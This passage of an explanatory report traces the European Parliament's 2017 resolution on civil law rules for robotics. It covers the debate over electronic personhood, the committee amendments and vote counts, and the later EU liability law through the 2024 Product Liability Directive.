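The signatories wanted European rules on AI and robotics that centred on protecting users and third parties. They objected only to paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, the adopted version of Delvaux's 31(f). They argued that it rested on a mistaken belief that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by self-learning robots. In the English text that Gizmodo quoted, they blamed this belief on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", science fiction and sensational press announcements. Nevejans had been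 more cautious in 2016, when she accepted that learning robots could make the cause of damage harder to establish.

They also argued that no existing legal status would fit a robot. A robot treated as a human being would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which they thought would contradict human rights law. A robot treated as a company would need people to represent and direct it, and they said robots had none. A trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, would be very complicated and would still need a human trustee.

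The signatories' argument about companies is weaker than the one in Nevejans's study. In the study, she accepted that a human being might represent the robot but called the result pointless. The signatories said that nobody represented a robot, but a legislature could require someone to, just as it requires companies to have directors. It is also odd that they rejected one model for lacking a human being and another for needing one.

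Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April. As Hansens reported, she said Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She preferred the risk management approach, in which whoever is best placed to prevent a risk is liable.

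Delvaux was right about what Parliament had requested. Nevejans had overstated the resolution in her call for signatures, describing it as proposing legal personality for robots. Delvaux had no plan for robot human rights either, but the signatories had some reason to raise the subject because her 2016 draft listed "natural persons" among the categories that robots might belong to.

Six days later, in Leaders League's interview *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux explained that an electronic personality could be used to raise money for victims when a robot's autonomy meant that nobody was liable. She said Bertolini and Bensoussan were among the experts who had proposed it. She also mentioned a more serious criticism than the one about human rights: consumer associations and experts feared that companies would no longer answer for their products and might take bigger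 risks. In Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, Konstantinos Amoiridis attributed a similar objection to Nevejans and the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

Amoiridis also quoted Delvaux as saying the aim was to keep a robot "a machine with a human backing it". This answers Nevejans's 2016 question about who would stand behind an electronic person. But if a human backs the robot, the law can hold that human liable and require insurance without making the robot a legal person.

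Amoiridis favoured a limited legal status for robots, like a company's. A register would show who was responsible for each robot, and the money the robot earned could pay for damage. But a robot might injure someone before it had earned anything, and many household robots will never earn anything.

### The STOA study on cyber-physical systems

JURI had also asked for evidence from STOA, Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology options. STOA launched a study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which are networks of computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. It looked ahead to 2050. Its method and conclusions appear in an article for STOA by van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), in *How will robots change our lives?*

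The researchers first described technical trends and their possible effects in seven areas, including healthcare, farming, manufacturing and transport. Technical experts and social scientists then discussed these effects, and the team developed scenarios to explore what might go wrong. Finally, in a step called "legal backcasting", the researchers worked back from the scenarios to the laws that might need changing. Legislators can use such scenarios to spot problems they might otherwise miss, but not to judge how likely those problems are.

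The main conclusions were broad. Machines that work close to people would require updated safety rules, and connected machines would raise questions about liability, privacy and data ownership. Van Woensel and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that has an accident while taking an unaccompanied child to school, and asked who would be responsible.

A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) presented the conclusions for seven policy areas, with the committees concerned and the laws they might need to revisit. It left open whether each problem needed a new EU law, national legislation, an international agreement or a voluntary standard. Nevejans, by contrast, told JURI which of Delvaux's solutions she would keep or drop.

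Van Woensel and colleagues published their article on 30 June 2016, a month after the date on Delvaux's draft. They suggested that other committees could use the study when writing their opinions on the draft. Delvaux did not cite the study in the draft, but the adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), lists it among the opening references.

STOA's staff also helped Delvaux directly. In the full Parliament's debate of 15 February 2017, she thanked her colleagues and Parliament's services, and "surtout l'équipe STOA" ("above all the STOA team"), for supporting the work (European Parliament, 2017). The STOA team may have shared results with the working group before the study came out, but Delvaux did not attribute any passage in the draft to them.

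## How did the text change before adoption, and what followed?

The Legal Affairs Committee kept the idea of electronic persons but put it off to the distant future, and dropped Delvaux's commitment to strict liability. The full Parliament then removed three more passages, including one on basic income. The Commission never proposed the directive that Parliament asked for, and no EU law makes a robot a legal person.

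### Six committees and 926 amendments

Delvaux's draft named four committees that would give opinions. The transport and civil liberties committees joined later as associated committees, which gave them more say over the parts closest to their own work. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version JURI sent to the full Parliament, includes their opinions and most of the dates:

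- The internal market committee voted on 11 October 2016, by 35 to 1 with 1 abstention.
- The environment committee (61 to 0) and the industry committee (54 to 1 with 3 abstentions) both voted on 13 October.
- The transport committee voted on 10 November, by 22 to 5.
- The civil liberties committee's opinion is dated 23 November.

The employment committee gave the sixth opinion.

JURI copied many of the other committees' passages almost word for word. It took the industry committee's principle that robots should complement human abilities, not replace them, and the internal market committee's rule that a robot approved in one member state should not need approval in another. Other additions covered energy use, electronic waste and the time a driver needs to take back control of a car. The text grew from 38 numbered paragraphs to 68, and most of the new ones had little to do with liability.

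The two committees differed on liability, though neither asked for electronic persons. The internal market committee thought car insurance might not need to change, because insurers and manufacturers had coped with new technology before. The transport committee wanted drivers to remain fully responsible if they still have to watch the road, but wanted the law changed for cars that need no supervision, with responsibility clearly divided between designers, component makers, assemblers, service providers and users.

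Parltrack lists 926 amendments, including those to the other committees' draft opinions. Therese Comodini Cachia of the European People's Party (EPP) tabled 31 of them, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)*. One called for a flexible definition of robots and AI that did not hinder innovation, and it became recital C. Delvaux also amended her own draft, and Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 19 amendments from her.

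### What the committee changed

JURI approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and tabled it on 27 January. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability (27) | Strict liability or risk management, after a Commission evaluation (53) | Same |
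| Electronic persons | Status with "specific rights and obligations" (31f) | Status "in the long run", to make good damage (59f) | Same |
| Responsibility for now | No statement | A human and not a robot (56) | Same |
| Money for the robot's fund | Could include investments, donations and the robot's fees (31b) | These sources removed (59b) | Same |
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible within decades, with human survival perhaps at stake (I) | Possible "in the long-term" (Q) | Same (P) |
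| Company reports on robot use | Compulsory (annex) | Removed | Absent |
| Robot tax | Absent | Worth examining (K) | Removed |
| Basic income | States should seriously consider it (23) | Part of a wider debate (44) | Removed |
| Collective claims by consumers | Absent | An option to study (59g) | Removed |

The change on strict liability probably mattered most to victims. Delvaux had wanted strict liability "as a rule", but the committee asked the Commission to choose between it and risk management. The two can be combined, because strict liability determines what a victim has to prove and risk management determines whom the victim can sue. A law could make the party best able to control the risk strictly liable, which is how Delvaux herself had described the manufacturer's strict liability in January.

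A small edit to the recitals also made strict liability look weaker. Delvaux had put "strict liability or liability without fault" in brackets as a label for the 1985 product liability rules. The committee removed the brackets and wrote that strict liability "may not be sufficient".

Other changes were improvements. In the delivery robot example, paragraph 28 of the draft could have left €20,000 of the passer-by's losses unpaid. The committee deleted the words that reduced other people's liability as a robot became more autonomous, and added that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". Someone would therefore have to pay the €20,000. The new paragraph 56 points to whoever trained the robot, whose responsibility now grows with the robot's ability to learn. This is strange, because the same paragraph warns courts not to confuse training with what a robot learns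 by itself.

Another change weakened the passer-by's protection somewhat. Delvaux's paragraph 31(c) had capped only claims for damaged property, but the committee's 59(c) no longer distinguished property damage from injury. Paragraph 52 still forbids lower compensation for injuries "on the sole grounds" that a machine caused them, but a manufacturer could argue that its liability was limited because it had paid into the fund, not because a machine caused the injury.

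Some of the editing was careless. After the committee cut the robot's investments and fees from 59(b), the paragraph said that the fund would "not only" pay for uninsured damage, but not what else the fund would do. The explanatory statement still said that the report demanded criteria for copyright in works created by robots, although the committee had removed that demand. The committee did correct Delvaux's claim that her proposals would cost nothing. Paragraph 67 now acknowledged that a new agency would have financial implications, and the committee asked the Commission only to consider such an agency.

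The committee also removed Delvaux's warning that AI might threaten human control and even "the survival of the species". It kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. But members added two requests that were missing from her draft's 38 paragraphs, one for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times" (paragraph 3) and one for research into the long-term risks of AI (paragraph 7).

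### How much matched Nevejans's advice?

Several changes match what Nevejans had recommended in October. The committee replaced "robots' liability" in the main paragraphs with "civil liability for damage caused by robots". It removed the "specific rights" of electronic persons and the payments to robots, both of which she had criticised. It also dropped the call for rules on how a machine could be responsible and the recital's list of possible categories for robots, which had included natural persons.

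The committee also deleted a reference to self-aware robots from the recital on Asimov's laws. The reference had troubled Nevejans, but members kept the mention of Asimov, which she had also wanted to leave out. They replaced other words that made robots sound human. A robot's "education" by a "teacher" became "training" by a "trainer", and its "independent" decisions became "quasi-independent".

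But the committee ignored much of Nevejans's advice. It kept the term "smart robot" and the definition of autonomy as independence from outside "influence". The Charter still combined codes and licences of different legal force, and the annex still referred to the "liability of robots". Most importantly, electronic persons remained among the options, and the strict liability she had supported became only one of two possibilities.

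None of this proves that members followed her. Industry had attacked the idea of electronic persons months earlier, and the internal market committee had voted the day before the date on her study. She may have influenced the wording in JURI, where members heard her in person, but the amendments could easily have come from others who disliked the draft for similar reasons.

### The debate and the vote

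The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February 2017. Michał Boni, who had written the civil liberties committee's opinion, wanted common standards and a register but said "this is not the time for strong regulation", according to the European Parliament's transcript (2017). He preferred a code of conduct and adjustments to existing laws. Delvaux used part of her speech to defend the passage on basic income. She asked for a rational debate, supported by experts and studies, on a universal income and how to pay for it. She said she did not want the debate killed before it had begun, according to the Parliament's French transcript.

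Parliament voted the next day, and its own services published two different results. The press release gave 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, while Parliament's legislative database, the Legislative Observatory, gave 451 to 138 with 20. The Polish edition of the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), confirms the press release's figures for the whole resolution. It lists the other figures a few lines earlier, as the result of a vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital on who could be held strictly liable. The Observatory's staff probably copied the wrong line.

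The difference matters because Parliament needed a majority of all its members, or 376 of 751. The report got 396 votes, only 20 more than it needed, while 451 would have given it a margin of 75.

Paragraph 59(f), on electronic persons, came closer to defeat. Members of the Eurosceptic EFDD group and a separate group of more than 38 members both proposed deleting it. Parliament rejected the deletion by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. Parltrack's breakdown shows that the vote split political groups. In Delvaux's own social democratic group, the Italians voted 17 to 4 to delete the paragraph and the Germans 21 to 2 to keep it. In the EPP, the Germans voted 16 to 12 to delete it and the Poles 20 to 1 to keep it. All 12 German Greens who voted supported deletion.

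The Liberals also asked for a separate vote on the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56. Without them, paragraph 56 would have permanently ruled out holding robots responsible, while paragraph 59(f) raised it as an option. Parliament kept the words. Together, the two paragraphs provide for human responsibility first and perhaps electronic persons much later, an order Delvaux had described in interviews but had not made clear in her draft.

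Parliament rejected Delvaux's call for a debate on new employment models and a possible basic income, the second half of paragraph 44, by 328 votes to 286. It approved the first half, on studying how robots might affect social security, by 582 to 34. It also rejected recital K, which suggested examining a robot tax to help retrain unemployed workers, by 302 to 288, and removed a third passage, 59(g), on a way for consumers to claim compensation together.

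Delvaux tweeted that she was disappointed and blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Her reaction in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) began with the word "pleased". Her complaint about the debate was fair, since the rejected sentence would not have committed anyone to a basic income. But Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income* exaggerated when it reported that the full Parliament had rejected many of the controversial proposals. Parliament removed three passages and kept the most controversial proposal.

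Parliament also adopted two amendments from Delvaux's group that credited STOA. One added STOA's study to the opening references, and the other added a statement that Parliament had drawn up the Charter on Robotics with help from STOA's Scientific Foresight Unit. The second is the clearest evidence of what STOA contributed, because Delvaux's draft had not said who helped with the Charter.

### How the Commission responded

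Before the vote, a Commission official told a seminar in Parliament that the committee's report "comes at the right time" (European Commission, *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe*, 2017). The Parliament Magazine reported another early response, that EU laws on machinery, product safety and aviation already applied to robots. That was true, but such laws mainly aim to prevent accidents and do little to settle who pays after one.

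Parliament also consulted the public between February and June 2017. Most respondents viewed robotics and AI positively but wanted public regulation, preferably at the European or international level. Respondents chose to take part, so the results do not show what Europeans in general thought.

Parltrack lists the Commission's formal reply to the resolution as SP(2017)310. No directive on civil law rules for robotics followed. In April 2018 the Commission published the AI strategy that had worried Nevejans and the other signatories, and it contained no plan for electronic persons.

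The Commission then asked an expert group on liability and new technologies for advice, and the group's November 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, rejected legal personality for autonomous systems as unnecessary. The experts argued that the harm such systems cause can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies should bear. Where it can't be traced this way, they thought new duties for those people or companies would work better than a new kind of legal person. They also pointed out that an electronic person would need its own money to pay victims, which would in effect cap liability and lead victims to try to sue the people behind the machine anyway. The experts preferred strict liability for whoever operates a technology that can cause serious harm in public places, with compulsory insurance for some of the risks.

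This objection is stronger than the open letter's because it applies even if an electronic person works exactly as its supporters intend. The delivery robot with €30,000 in its fund would leave its victims €60,000 short, and they would have good reason to seek the rest from the manufacturer.

Parliament itself abandoned the idea of legal personality for AI systems on 20 October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The German EPP member Axel Voss wrote the resolution. Members now considered legal personality unnecessary because the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. They asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, with compulsory insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable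 unless they could show they were not at fault. If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, its operator would owe both victims the full €90,000.

Bertolini was less dismissive of legal personality in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study he wrote for JURI in July 2020. He still saw machines as products and found nothing in their nature that entitled them to be persons. But he thought legal personality could sometimes be useful as a technical device, as it is for companies. This was close to what he and Palmerini had told the committee in 2014. He mainly recommended making a single party, the one best placed to manage the risk, strictly liable to the victim. This would combine the two approaches that Parliament had asked the Commission to choose between in 2017.

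### EU law in December 2026

The Commission made two proposals on 28 September 2022. The first, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Governments and Parliament did not agree on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Bertolini criticised the EU's approach in another study for JURI in 2025 and again argued for strict liability, this time for high-risk AI systems.

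The second proposal became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. As of 5 December, the 1985 rules will apply to new products for four more days, and they will continue to cover products sold earlier.

The new directive deals with several of the problems that Delvaux described in 2016. Software counts as a product, even when it is not part of a robot. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or its link to the damage if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. Liability still requires a defect, so this is not the general strict liability for robots that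 Delvaux wanted.

Under these rules, the passer-by in the delivery robot example could sue the manufacturer for the full €40,000 if the robot was defective. The shopkeeper could not recover the €50,000 under the directive, which does not cover property used only for business. That claim would depend on national law, as it would have in 2015.

The idea in 59(g) has also become law, through a separate directive on representative actions passed in 2020. It lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including for damage from defective products.
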